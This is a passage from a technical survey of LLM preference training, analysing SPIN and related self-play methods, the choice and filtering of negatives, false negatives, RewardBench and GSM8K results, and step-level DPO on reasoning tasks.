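| 0% | 63.3% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 11.3% | 39.9% |

When 45% of the labels are wrong, they are barely better than coin tosses. A reward model trained on them labels new samples badly, so the next policy generates its samples from a worse starting point. SPIN has no reward model, but it has a similar weakness because it assumes that the demonstration is better than the model's own sample. As the model approaches the demonstrator's quality, this assumption is wrong for a growing share of pairs, up to half of them if the two become equally good. Fresh samples can't fix this, because the error is in the labels.

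### Difficulty

Near misses worked better as negatives in the Likra experiment, but Razin and colleagues found that pairs of similar answers cause the most displacement. Both can be true, because a near miss isolates the fault to be corrected but also shares most of its text with the preferred answer. Negatives of medium difficulty would be a sensible compromise, and some direct evidence supports them.

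*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each preference pair contributes to performance on other pairs. Its measure, an approximate influence function, multiplies the gradient of the loss on one pair by the average gradient on a validation set. A large positive value means that a training step on that pair also lowers the validation loss. The researchers computed this value for 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and split the pairs into thirds.

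Training on the lowest third, where many pairs were probably mislabelled or ambiguous, made the models worse at ordering unseen pairs. The highest third helped at first, but then the models overfitted, widening the margins of a few unseen pairs while shrinking those of many others. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. A pair that helped one model could harm another.

Computing influence takes hours even for small models, so the selection method approximates it with two scores that are faster to compute. The first is the current model's implicit reward margin, and the second is the difference between the current model's loss on the pair and that of a model trained on the validation set. Training on the 50% to 64% of pairs selected by both scores raised win rates by an average of 13.6 points over training on the full data. These were ordinary labelled pairs, not demonstration–sample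 pairs, but the finding that a pair's usefulness depends on the model is a good argument for choosing negatives from the model's current output and choosing again as it improves.

### How many negatives

In the Self-Contrast table, increasing the number of negatives from one to eight raised the MT-Bench score by 0.13 on UltraChat and 0.11 on Nectar. Going from eight to 16 changed it by −0.01 and +0.02, which is negligible on a test with 80 conversations. Scores kept improving only on Anthropic-HH. Liu and colleagues report that extra negatives were about as useful as tripling the number of labelled preference pairs.

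They explain the gain as a reduction in noise. People's preferred answers to a prompt tend to resemble each other, they argue, while bad answers are bad in many different ways. The gradient from a negative therefore varies more than the gradient from a positive. Let $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ be the two variances, and assume for simplicity that the gradients are uncorrelated. One positive with $m$ negatives then has the same noise as $l$ separate preference pairs when

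$$\sigma_+^2 + \frac{\sigma_-^2}{m} = \frac{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2}{l}.$$

If the negatives' variance is nine times the positives', nine negatives are as good as five pairs, and adding more negatives can never match more than ten pairs. If the positives vary as much as the negatives, the limit is two pairs. Equal variance seems realistic for creative writing, where there are many ways to write a good poem.

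The argument concerns only noise, so it doesn't guarantee that the average gradient from many negatives is useful. With unfiltered samples from the current model, that average is zero at the first step, and adding more samples brings the step closer to plain SFT. Each extra negative also adds a training pair, so a pass over the data with 16 negatives per demonstration contains 16 times as many pairs as a pass with one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from longer training. This is consistent with the results in SPACE, where extra samples gave an early lead that had almost disappeared by the third round.

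### How the sampling distribution shapes the result

Source, freshness and difficulty all change the distribution from which the compared answers come. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out the consequences for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with an exact solution. Both answers in a pair come from a sampling distribution $\mu$, and a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $P(y \succ y')$. In this report's notation, the trained policy is

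$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

This solution has the same form as the RLHF solution, but an answer's reward is replaced by its average probability of being preferred to a sample. Changing the samples therefore changes the reward.

Comparisons with poor answers barely separate the good ones. Suppose answer A beats B 70% of the time and both beat C 95% of the time. If 80% of the samples are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A wins 88% of its comparisons and B wins 84%. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, A ends up 1.5 times as likely as B. If only 10% of the samples are C, the win rates are 63.5% and 45.5%, and A ends up six times as likely as B. Chen and colleagues prove that weak samples have this effect in a broad class of cases with a few strong answers and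 a long tail of weak ones. Sampling more of the strong answers separates them better, but it also makes the policy less varied.

The effect can build up when each round's policy supplies samples for the next. Let $f$ be the fraction of samples that come from the current policy, and let $a$ measure how closely the reference model follows that policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference replaced every round. Chen and colleagues identify two ways this process can go wrong.

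The first arises if preferences form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + c$. This can happen when different labellers, or the same labeller on different pairs, care about different qualities. Giving all three answers equal probability is a balance point, but the policy will oscillate around it instead of settling if

$$a^2 + \frac{c^2 f^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

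With a fixed reference, $\beta = 0.1$ and 80% win rates, the oscillation begins once more than 58% of the samples come from the current policy. A separate theorem guarantees convergence in this example when that share is below about 38%. If the reference changes completely every round, the condition holds for any amount of fresh sampling.

The second problem can occur even without a cycle. If people rank the answers consistently, replacing the reference every round eventually moves all the probability to the top answer. When $a$ is below 1, the policy keeps some variety, but this shrinks as $f/(\beta(1-a))$ grows. A developer can counter both problems by mixing in older samples, raising $\beta$ or anchoring the policy to a fixed reference.

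Chen and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations on HelpSteer, a set of rated answers. They applied the update formula to groups of four answers with known preference probabilities, without training a language model, and found both oscillation and collapse. Of the groups they kept, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 had a consistent ranking, so collapse looks like the more common risk. They also showed similar behaviour for DPO. The theory assumes that each pair is judged on its merits, so it applies more directly to methods like self-rewarding than to SPIN, where the label depends on who wrote the answer.

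### When the preferred answer matters more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the focus on negatives is misplaced, because the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve. The trained model can't reasonably be expected to write much better answers than those. Once the two answers in a pair differ enough, making the non-preferred one worse adds little. The paper suggests that wide gaps seem to help mainly because they tend to come with better preferred answers.

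The Self-Contrast results are broadly compatible with this. With the preferred answers fixed, changing the choice and number of self-generated negatives changed MT-Bench scores by about a third of a point on each chat dataset. The SFT model trained on Nectar, however, started 0.88 points above the one trained on UltraChat. Better demonstrations therefore seem to help more than better negatives, although the two SFT runs also differed in their prompts and amounts of data, which may account for some of the gap. Much of the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concerns lowering the quality of negatives, which leaves open how much it helps to make them more relevant.

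*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the idea that the quality of the preferred answers limits how good the trained model can become. The experiment uses DPO to train the open model Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which both answers come from weak models. With preferred answers from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 model, which was trained on much better preferred answers written by strong models. With preferred answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score on GSM8K rose by 5.5 points, even though Llama is worse than the starting model at those problems.

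DPO can learn from a pair of answers that are both worse than what the model already writes, because its gradient depends on the difference between them. If only the preferred answer includes an arithmetic check, training on the pair reinforces checking arithmetic. The quality of the preferred answers is more likely to limit the model in SFT, or in DPO with a heavy SFT term, where the model has to reproduce those answers. It may also limit the model in long DPO runs, as the model moves closer to the data.

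In delta learning, a weak answer can be useful as the preferred one, but only if the other answer is worse. Suppose the model's own answers score 7 out of 10 for quality. A pair of weak answers scoring 5 and 3 is still labeled correctly when the 5 is preferred. But if the 5 is used as a demonstration and paired with the model's own 7 as the negative, the label is backwards. Delta learning therefore doesn't imply that weak demonstrations work with self-generated negatives.

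### False negatives

A self-generated answer that is as good as the demonstration is a false negative. False negatives are easiest to count when answers are either right or wrong. If a model solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems and we sample one answer for each of 100 problems, about 60 of the resulting pairs penalise a correct answer. Such a pair doesn't directly teach the model to be wrong, since the demonstration is correct too. It teaches the model to prefer the demonstration's version of a correct answer, and it takes up training that could have gone to correcting a real mistake.

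With a verifier, we can sample several answers to each prompt and keep only the wrong ones as negatives. If we sample eight answers and each is correct independently with probability 0.6, the chance that all eight are correct is $0.6^8 \approx 0.017$. About 98% of prompts would therefore yield at least one true negative.

That figure assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model, which is never true of real problem sets. If the model succeeds 90% of the time on half the problems and 30% on the rest, its overall rate is still 60%, but only about 78% of prompts yield a wrong answer in eight tries. If it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others, only 40% do. True negatives also become scarcer as the model improves. At a success rate of 90% on every problem, 57% of prompts yield a wrong answer in eight tries, and at 98% only 15% do. A developer then has to sample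 more or find harder prompts.

### Filters

Each filter decides differently which samples to keep as negatives, and each makes its own kind of mistake.

| Filter | Keeps a sample as a negative if | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model wrote it | Keeps every answer as good as the demonstration |
| Similarity | It is far from the demonstration in meaning | Keeps good answers that take another approach, discards near misses |
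| Model as judge | A reward model or language model scores it lower | Repeats the judge's biases |
| Answer check | Its final answer is wrong | Discards right answers with faulty reasoning |

The similarity filter needs only the demonstration and an embedding model, not preference labels or a judge. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to estimate how many of the selected negatives were really worse than the demonstration. Making the filter stricter, so that it kept only the least similar samples, steadily increased that share. Past a certain point, though, it lowered the trained model's MT-Bench score because the remaining negatives were too easy or off topic. They settled on the least similar 25% for the two chat datasets and 75% for Anthropic-HH, so the cutoff needs tuning on each dataset. Selecting negatives with the reward model worked even better than filtering by similarity.

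The filter seems badly suited to mathematics. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a word problem about tennis balls, with the answer 11. A solution that copies the demonstration's steps but ends in 12 would look very similar to the demonstration, so the filter would tend to discard it, even though a near miss like this would be a useful negative. The filter might also keep a correct solution as a negative if it took an unusual route.

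A judge can compare responses on more than their wording, but it also makes mistakes. The self-rewarding model agreed with human rankings on 79% of pairs in its first round and 82% in its third, so it still disagreed on roughly one in five.

Xie (2026), in *Formula SPIN*, uses a stricter check. The task is to turn a request in English into a spreadsheet formula, so a program can run the model's formula and the reference formula on the same table and compare the results. The method, FormulaSPIN, adds a weight to each pair in the SPIN loss:

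- A formula identical to the reference, or one that fails to run, gets weight 0.
- A formula with the wrong result gets weight 1.
- A formula with the right result in a different form, such as A1+A2+A3 for SUM(A1:A3), gets a small weight of at most 0.25. The weight is 0.25 times the share of such formulas among all those with a non-zero weight or a wrong result.

The last group consists of false negatives. Plain SPIN would penalise SUM(A1:A3) in one example and reward it in another, depending on which form the reference uses. In Xie's first round, about 71% of the sampled formulas matched the reference exactly, 5% had syntax errors, 12.5% were right in another form, and the remaining 11.5% or so were wrong. An exact match does no harm in SPIN, because its two log-ratios cancel. More than half of the samples that were neither exact matches nor syntax errors were false negatives.

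Xie held out some of about 70,000 pairs of requests and formulas for validation and testing, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest, first with SFT and then with four rounds of self-play. The table shows test scores, including those for runs with a fixed weight on equivalent formulas.

| Training | Same formula as the reference | Same result as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2% | 81.1% |
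| Further SFT | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| Plain SPIN | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs labelled with GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 84.5% |
| Filtered self-play, equivalents at weight 0 | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| Filtered self-play, equivalents at weight 0.10 | 72.3% | 85.4% |
| FormulaSPIN, adaptive weight | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Plain SPIN improved on SFT in its first round and then began to get worse. Removing the false negatives by giving them weight 0 raised the share of correct results from 82.4% to 86.9%, and the full method added only 0.2 points more. The full method's larger gain is in reproducing the reference formula exactly, which is a matter of style. Xie checked 500 examples by hand and found that about 18% of the reference formulas could have been shorter or more idiomatic.

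The paper credits much of the method's success to the adaptive weight, which is supposed to shift training from correctness to style as the model improves. But on the published figures, the weight only rises from about 0.13 in the first round to 0.14 in the last. It is hard to see why this should do so much better than a fixed weight of 0.10, so some other difference between the runs may be involved. The benefit of dropping false negatives is easier to believe, because it has an obvious mechanism and shows up in the measure it should affect.

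Running a formula on one table can also miss errors. If cell A6 is empty, SUM(A1:A5) and SUM(A1:A6) give the same total, so the filter would treat a wrong cell range as a difference in style. Testing each formula on several versions of the table would catch many such coincidences.

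## Chat and reasoning gains within the same experiments

A program can check a spreadsheet formula or the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check most responses to chat requests. Demonstrations and self-generated negatives may therefore help more on one kind of task than the other. Comparing a chat score from one paper with a mathematics score from another can't show whether they do, because the models, data and test settings also differ. The useful evidence comes from experiments that tested the same trained model on several kinds of task.

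### The AIHF reward model on RewardBench

Li and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). One model learned only from the UltraFeedback preference pairs. The AIHF model learned jointly from those pairs and from UltraChat demonstrations compared with the policy's own samples.

| Category | Pairs | Preferences only | Both, jointly | Change |
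|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.11% | 94.41% | −0.70 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 56.58% | 55.37% | −1.21 |
| Safety | 740 | 63.69% | 63.98% | +0.29 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 69.22% | 76.75% | +7.53 |
| Average of four | | 71.15% | 72.63% | +1.48 |

The rise in the average comes entirely from reasoning, since the other three categories together lowered it by 0.4 points. Each of those three changed by only two to six pairs. The sampling error of a reasoning score is about 1.3 points, so the reasoning gain is unlikely to be due to the benchmark's choice of questions. It could still be due to chance in training, because Li and colleagues report only one training run for each kind of reward model.

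Ordinary chat didn't improve because the preference-only model already ordered 95% of the chat pairs correctly, which left little room to improve. Many of those pairs are easy. Some pair an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and others pair an answer rated 10 out of 10 with one rated 1.

Chat Hard and Safety had plenty of room for improvement, though. The best open reward model that Lambert and colleagues tested, with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.8% on Chat Hard and 92.2% on Safety. About 70% of the Chat Hard pairs are adversarial, and in many of these the worse answer reads well but answers a slightly different request. One Zephyr model got 84% of the ordinary hard chat pairs right but only 17% of one adversarial set. Demonstrations may not help with such pairs. A model's own samples usually address the prompt, so comparing them with demonstrations provides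 few examples of answers that don't.

### Who wrote the reasoning answers

A reward model trained on demonstrations and samples can lower its loss by learning to recognise who wrote a response, and part of RewardBench's reasoning category might reward the same ability. The category's score gives equal weight to mathematics and code. The mathematics half has 447 pairs, each with a reference solution written by a person and a wrong solution generated by a language model. The code half has 984 pairs, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and the two often differ by only one or two tokens.

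Knowing which solution a human wrote is therefore enough to identify the preferred one in mathematics, but it barely helps in code. A reward model that always chose the human solution in mathematics and guessed in code would score 75%, only slightly below AIHF's 76.75%. The whole gain could have come from a 15-point rise in accuracy on mathematics.

*AceMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics, cites Kim and colleagues, who warn that the human solutions in these pairs tend to be shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones, which may partly explain why reward models can score above 95% on the pairs. They built a harder test, RewardMATH, in which GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution and the reward model has to pick it out from nine wrong ones. Most reward models score about 30% or less on it.

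That drop somewhat exaggerates the problem, because picking the right solution from ten is harder than picking it from two. If comparisons were independent, a judge that picks the right solution in 87.5% of pairwise comparisons would pick it over all nine alternatives only 30% of the time.

The authorship explanation also seems to imply the wrong preference in the mathematics pairs. ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat dialogues, so a reward model that had learned to recognise its demonstrators should favour machine-written text, and in those pairs the machine-written solution is the wrong one.

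Length bias is a more plausible explanation. Labellers and model judges often favour longer answers, and a reward model trained only on preferences may learn to do the same, which would hurt it when the correct solution is the shorter one. Comparing demonstrations with the model's own samples could dilute this bias, since a model that has already had SFT on UltraChat probably writes answers of similar length to the demonstrations. Scores from the starting model, mistral-7b-sft-beta, offer some support for this explanation. Its log-probabilities, which penalise length, ranked 74% of the reasoning pairs correctly but did worse than chance on chat.

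Li and colleagues publish only the combined reasoning score. Reporting the code pairs separately would be an easy way to test whether authorship or length explains the reasoning gain, because neither could explain a gain on those pairs.

### Correct steps or a weak baseline

The more interesting possibility is that demonstrations contain information about correct reasoning that preference pairs lack. A model's samples contain errors that the demonstrations avoid, and a reward model could learn to detect them even though UltraChat consists of general dialogue rather than worked solutions.

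The demonstration-only reward model of Zeng, Liu and colleagues gives this some support. It started from the same model and scored 88% on reasoning and 80% on chat. AIHF's scores fall between those and the preference-only model's in both categories, as one would expect if comparisons with the model's own samples raise a reward model's reasoning score and lower its chat score. But both experiments used the same benchmark, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the reasoning gains come from recognising correct steps or from style.

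The preference-only baseline is also weak. Lambert and colleagues list five models of about 7 billion parameters whose training ended with DPO on UltraFeedback. Their implicit rewards scored between 71.7% and 77.9% on reasoning, all above the 69.2% of Li and colleagues' preference-only model. The highest-scoring model, zephyr-7b-beta, was trained from mistral-7b-sft-beta, the same starting model that Li and colleagues used. Preference pairs can therefore bring this starting model to the reasoning score that AIHF reached, without demonstrations in the reward.

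Li and colleagues' own DPO baseline casts more doubt on the comparison. Its implicit reward scored 47.3% on reasoning, below chance and 30 points below zephyr-7b-beta. They don't report its chat score, but the average they give implies about 37%, compared with 95.3% for zephyr-7b-beta. Two DPO models with the same starting point and nearly the same data shouldn't differ this much, and an error in scoring the baseline is a more likely explanation than anything about DPO.

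### From the reward model to the policy

If the joint reward had learned to recognize correct reasoning, we would hope the policy also improved at mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which scores solutions by a model's own confidence, reports that a model's accuracy as a judge correlates strongly with its reasoning ability. This correlation is across models and may not hold for one model during training, but it is a reason to check the policy's mathematics.

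The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter policies, all trained from mistral-7b-sft-beta. ARC is ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense.

| Model | Data used after SFT | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | Winogrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 39.88 | 42.96 | 54.69 | 82.23 | 77.27 | 59.72 |
| SPIN | Demonstrations | 39.50 | 43.66 | 58.45 | 83.59 | 78.30 | 58.60 |
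| zephyr-7b-beta | Preferences | 33.51 | 55.18 | 59.64 | 84.19 | 77.82 | 59.76 |
| DPO | Preferences | 39.20 | 53.17 | 62.80 | 85.13 | 79.40 | 59.41 |
| IPO | Preferences | 42.91 | 48.29 | 58.02 | 83.93 | 79.24 | 60.07 |
| Direct AIHF | Both | 39.80 | 60.03 | 61.17 | 85.71 | 79.00 | 60.02 |
| Self-Play AIHF | Both | 44.20 | 58.29 | 61.77 | 85.53 | 78.53 | 58.66 |
| AIHF | Both | 40.56 | 58.38 | 63.90 | 86.23 | 79.24 | 60.18 |

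GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the difference between two scores near 40% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, or somewhat less because both models are tested on the same problems. AIHF's 0.68-point gain over the starting model and its 1.36-point lead over DPO are both well within that.

Self-Play AIHF's gain of 4.32 points is a little over two standard errors, but with seven trained models in the table, one result of that size could still be due to chance. IPO, which uses no demonstrations, scored only 1.29 points lower. The best-supported change in mathematics is zephyr-7b-beta's loss of 6.37 points, but Li and colleagues' own DPO run, also on UltraFeedback, lost almost nothing.

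Besides question sampling, variation between training rounds adds noise to the scores. When Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SPIN in the *SPACE* experiments, its GSM8K score went from 38.3 after the first round to 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7. Each of the first three changes is larger than Self-Play AIHF's gain, and Self-Play AIHF draws its samples the same way as SPIN. A single score from the end of such a run depends a good deal on when the run stopped.

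The joint methods' clearest gain was on TruthfulQA, where AIHF scored 15 points above the starting model and 5 above DPO. This benchmark accounted for more than half of AIHF's lead over DPO on the six-benchmark average. The version used here measures how much probability the model gives to true statements in a fixed list. The model doesn't write an answer, and the benchmark tests neither chat nor reasoning in the usual sense.

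The reward model's 7.5-point gain on reasoning thus came with almost no gain on GSM8K. The reward model may have learned something about style that helped on RewardBench's pairs but didn't make solutions more accurate. The policy's training prompts may also have contained little mathematics, so that even an excellent reward model would have had few solutions to score. Self-Play AIHF did best on GSM8K without a separate reward model, which is another reason to doubt that the better RewardBench score made much difference.

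### Self-play methods by type of task

Li and colleagues didn't test the 7-billion-parameter policies on anything resembling chat. They scored dialogue replies only for the smaller Pythia policies, which they didn't test on mathematics. Wang and colleagues' two papers on self-play come closer, because they include IFEval, which tests how well a model follows checkable instructions. The table shows scores after the fifth round of self-play on the tests that the two papers share. Knowledge is the average of MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Commonsense is the average of HellaSwag, Winogrande and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

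| Paper and starting model | Training | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge | Commonsense | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Triplets*, Zephyr | None | 25.9 | 38.2 | 67.2 | 2.8 |
| *Triplets*, Zephyr | SFT, 200,000 demonstrations | 42.3 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 19.3 |
| *Triplets*, Zephyr | SPIN, 50,000 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 67.0 | 22.9 |
| *Triplets*, Zephyr | T-SPIN, 50,000 | 40.7 | 39.1 | 67.3 | 31.1 |
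| *SPACE*, Mistral | None | 37.7 | 39.2 | 67.2 | 23.6 |
| *SPACE*, Mistral | SPIN, 50,000 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 67.5 | 25.7 |
| *SPACE*, Mistral | SPACE, 50,000 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 68.1 | 35.9 |

Both newer methods improved mathematics and, to a greater extent, instruction following. This differs from the RewardBench results, in which reasoning improved but chat did not. GSM8K and IFEval accounted for 88% of T-SPIN's total gain over ten benchmarks and about half of SPACE's. Most of the rest of SPACE's gain came from TruthfulQA and ARC, which are not in the table because *Triplets Better Than Pairs* doesn't use them.

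The mathematics gains were on school word problems and mostly didn't extend to other kinds of reasoning. T-SPIN raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, only from 1.75% to 3.84%. The score on MuSR, which requires several steps of deduction from a short story, rose by 0.8 points. BBH rose by 0.4 points with T-SPIN and by 1.0 with SPACE. A general improvement in reasoning should have produced a larger gain on at least one of these benchmarks.

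Part of the gain on Zephyr may be recovered performance. This Zephyr is pretrained Mistral after SFT, yet it starts far below pretrained Mistral on GSM8K and IFEval. Wang and colleagues used a plain instruction-and-response template instead of the format Zephyr had learned, so training may have partly adapted the model to the new template. The SFT row supports this, since further SFT on UltraChat, which Zephyr had already been trained on, raised GSM8K and IFEval by over 16 points each but left knowledge and commonsense scores unchanged.

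Format can affect scores even when the template stays the same. Li and colleagues scored GSM8K by strict matching, which counts a right answer as wrong if it isn't in the expected form.

When the baseline is SFT instead of the untrained starting point, T-SPIN's advantage is almost entirely in instruction following. It scored 12 points higher than SFT on IFEval but 1.6 points lower on GSM8K. SPIN did worse than SFT on GSM8K and also lost knowledge, as its MMLU score fell 3.3 points from the starting point, far outside sampling error on a test with about 14,000 questions.

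The two gains also came at different times. SPACE reached 45.4 on GSM8K by the second round and added only 0.6 over the next three rounds, while its IFEval score rose from 31.5 to 35.9. T-SPIN gained nothing on GSM8K after the second round but added 4.1 points on IFEval. Two sequences are weak evidence, but they suggest that fresh samples keep exposing faults in instruction following after they stop helping with arithmetic.

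### More samples, different effects

Wang and colleagues' tests of how many samples to draw per demonstration make the contrast sharper. The average over ten benchmarks hardly depended on the number by the third round, but it combined two opposite trends. These are the scores for SPACE on Mistral-7B:

| Samples per demonstration | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | IFEval, round 1 | IFEval, round 2 |
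|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 45.4 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| 7 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 36.9 | 40.6 |

With seven samples instead of one, IFEval scores were 9 to 10 points higher in both rounds. GSM8K scores were the same in the first round and 4 points lower in the second and third. The extra negatives seem to have helped the model follow instructions but not solve math problems, and may have made it slightly worse at them.

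This may be because samples on UltraChat prompts differ from the demonstrations mostly in form, such as length, layout and how closely they follow the request. More samples would then reveal more of the model's errors in form, which IFEval checks, but little about its arithmetic, which those prompts rarely involve. However, using seven samples also made each round of training take almost four times as long, so longer training could explain both trends.

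IFEval scores are also noisy, since the two papers' SPIN runs on Zephyr differed by 11 points. The difference between using one sample and seven is no larger than that, although it appears in two rounds and grows steadily with the number of samples in both. T-SPIN's third answer also seems to have helped instruction following most, since removing it lowered the final IFEval score by 7.9 points and the GSM8K score by 2.6.

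### What the tests leave out

IFEval is a narrow proxy for chat quality. A program could check that the student's email to the professor has fewer than 100 words or contains the word "deadline", but not whether the apology sounds sincere or the new date is reasonable. The student might therefore not want to send an email that passes every check.

RewardBench's chat categories cover broader quality, but they test how well a reward model judges other models' answers, not what a policy writes after training on that reward. Most of the leaderboard tests compare the probabilities of given options, so the model writes nothing. To compare chat and reasoning gains properly, a study would need ratings of the policies' open-ended answers, from people or a reliable judge, and mathematics scores from the same policies over several training runs. None of these three papers reports both for the same policies.

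The experiments also cover a limited range of difficulty. When Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, the best open reward model, with 8 billion parameters, already scored 97.3% on its reasoning category, well above AIHF's rise from 69% to 77%. GSM8K is similarly easy for stronger models. MATH would leave them more room to improve, but T-SPIN's Zephyr solved fewer than 4% of its problems, so small differences there mean little. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* dates from 2026, but its starting models are from 2023.

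All three papers also took their demonstrations from UltraChat, so their mathematics scores measure how well training on general dialogue carries over to school word problems. A model trained on worked solutions might behave differently.

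## Learning to reason from expert solutions and failed attempts

In mathematics and programming, a verifier (a program that compares an answer with a reference or runs it against tests) can often check whether an answer is correct. A developer can then label only the model's wrong samples as non-preferred, instead of all its samples, and can use its correct samples as preferred answers. This removes most false negatives, which are good samples labeled as non-preferred. If the model writes both answers in each pair, it also removes the shortcut of telling them apart by who wrote them.

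Verifiers usually check only the final answer, so they can still mislabel the reasoning. A solution with two errors that cancel out is marked correct, while an error in the last line alone causes every step to be marked wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time.

### Correct against incorrect solutions

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-chat, a model ten times the size of those in most self-play experiments. On GSM8K, each round had four steps:

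1. Sample 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. Sort them by whether the final answer matches the reference, and add the human-written solution to the correct ones.
3. Form 10 pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and skip problems with no incorrect solutions.
4. Train on the DPO loss plus the average log-likelihood per token of the correct solution, with the previous version of the model as the reference.

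Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. The experiment was repeated for three rounds on ARC-Challenge and on MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, first round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
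| DPO with the likelihood term, last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised first-round accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, but by only 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Without the term, correct solutions became less likely during training on GSM8K, an effect called likelihood displacement. Running SFT before DPO was not a substitute for the term. With the published settings and a 200-token solution, the term initially adds only a tenth to DPO's gradient on the correct solution's log-probability. It exceeds DPO's gradient once the implicit reward gap between the correct and incorrect solutions reaches about 3, so it mainly helps late in training, by keeping the correct solution's probability from falling.

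Comparing SFT on correct solutions with the first round of the full method shows the effect of the failed attempts, because only the full method also uses incorrect solutions. Adding them raised accuracy by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on MATH, which removed 23%, 25% and 1% of the errors left after SFT. The gain on MATH is barely larger than its standard error of about 0.75. This pattern agrees with the gradient argument that rejected samples are most informative on prompts the model usually gets right, since the untrained model solved most ARC-Challenge questions and few MATH problems. The agreement is only suggestive, because the three tasks also differ in other ways.

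Drawing new pairs from the updated model also helped. A second round of training reached 78.0% on GSM8K, compared with 74.8% from doubling the number of pairs drawn from the starting model. But as the model improved, it stopped giving wrong answers to many of the ARC-Challenge questions, so the number of training pairs for that benchmark fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000.

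The method needed little expert reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, which provides only the correct option and no worked solutions, accuracy still rose by 8.9 points. On GSM8K, SFT on the human-written solutions alone reached 63.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the 65.2% for SFT on the correct solutions that the model had mostly written itself.

### Finding the faulty step

Most steps in a failed solution may be sound, but DPO on whole solutions lowers the probability of all of them. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tried to direct the penalty at the step that caused the failure. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write and solve new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, then used these solutions as demonstrations for two 7-billion-parameter models.

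Adding more demonstrations for SFT reduced errors slowly. With $D$ problems, the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH. Training on the fine-tuned model's own correct solutions to the same problems worked better. Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept up to four correct ones, which helped as much as doubling the number of problems. They suggest that a model can fit text like its own without memorising it.

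However, training on more and more correct solutions to a fixed set of problems made results level off or get worse. Some solutions reach the right answer despite an irrelevant or mistaken step, and SFT reinforces that step along with the rest. Ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect solutions didn't fix this either, since its performance largely stopped improving as the number of problems grew.

Their alternative, per-step DPO, looks for the first step from which the model can no longer recover, which they call the "first pit". One GSM8K problem says that Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. Suppose the model writes:

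1. In April she sold 48.
2. In May she sold 48 × 2 = 96.
3. In total she sold 48 + 96 = 144.

We can find the pit by having the model continue several times from the end of each step and counting how often it reaches 72. If it succeeds 80% of the time after step 1, 5% after step 2 and never after step 3, the pit is step 2. The training pair then uses the teacher's complete solution as the preferred answer and the failed attempt through step 2 as the non-preferred one. This avoids penalizing the addition in step 3, which is correct given what came before. Step 1 probably appears in the teacher's solution too, so the increase and decrease in its probability largely cancel.

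A step's advantage is the change in the success rate at that step, which is −75 points for step 2 here. Setlur and colleagues prove that their scheme is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. An error that the model usually notices and corrects has an advantage near zero, so it gets little weight.

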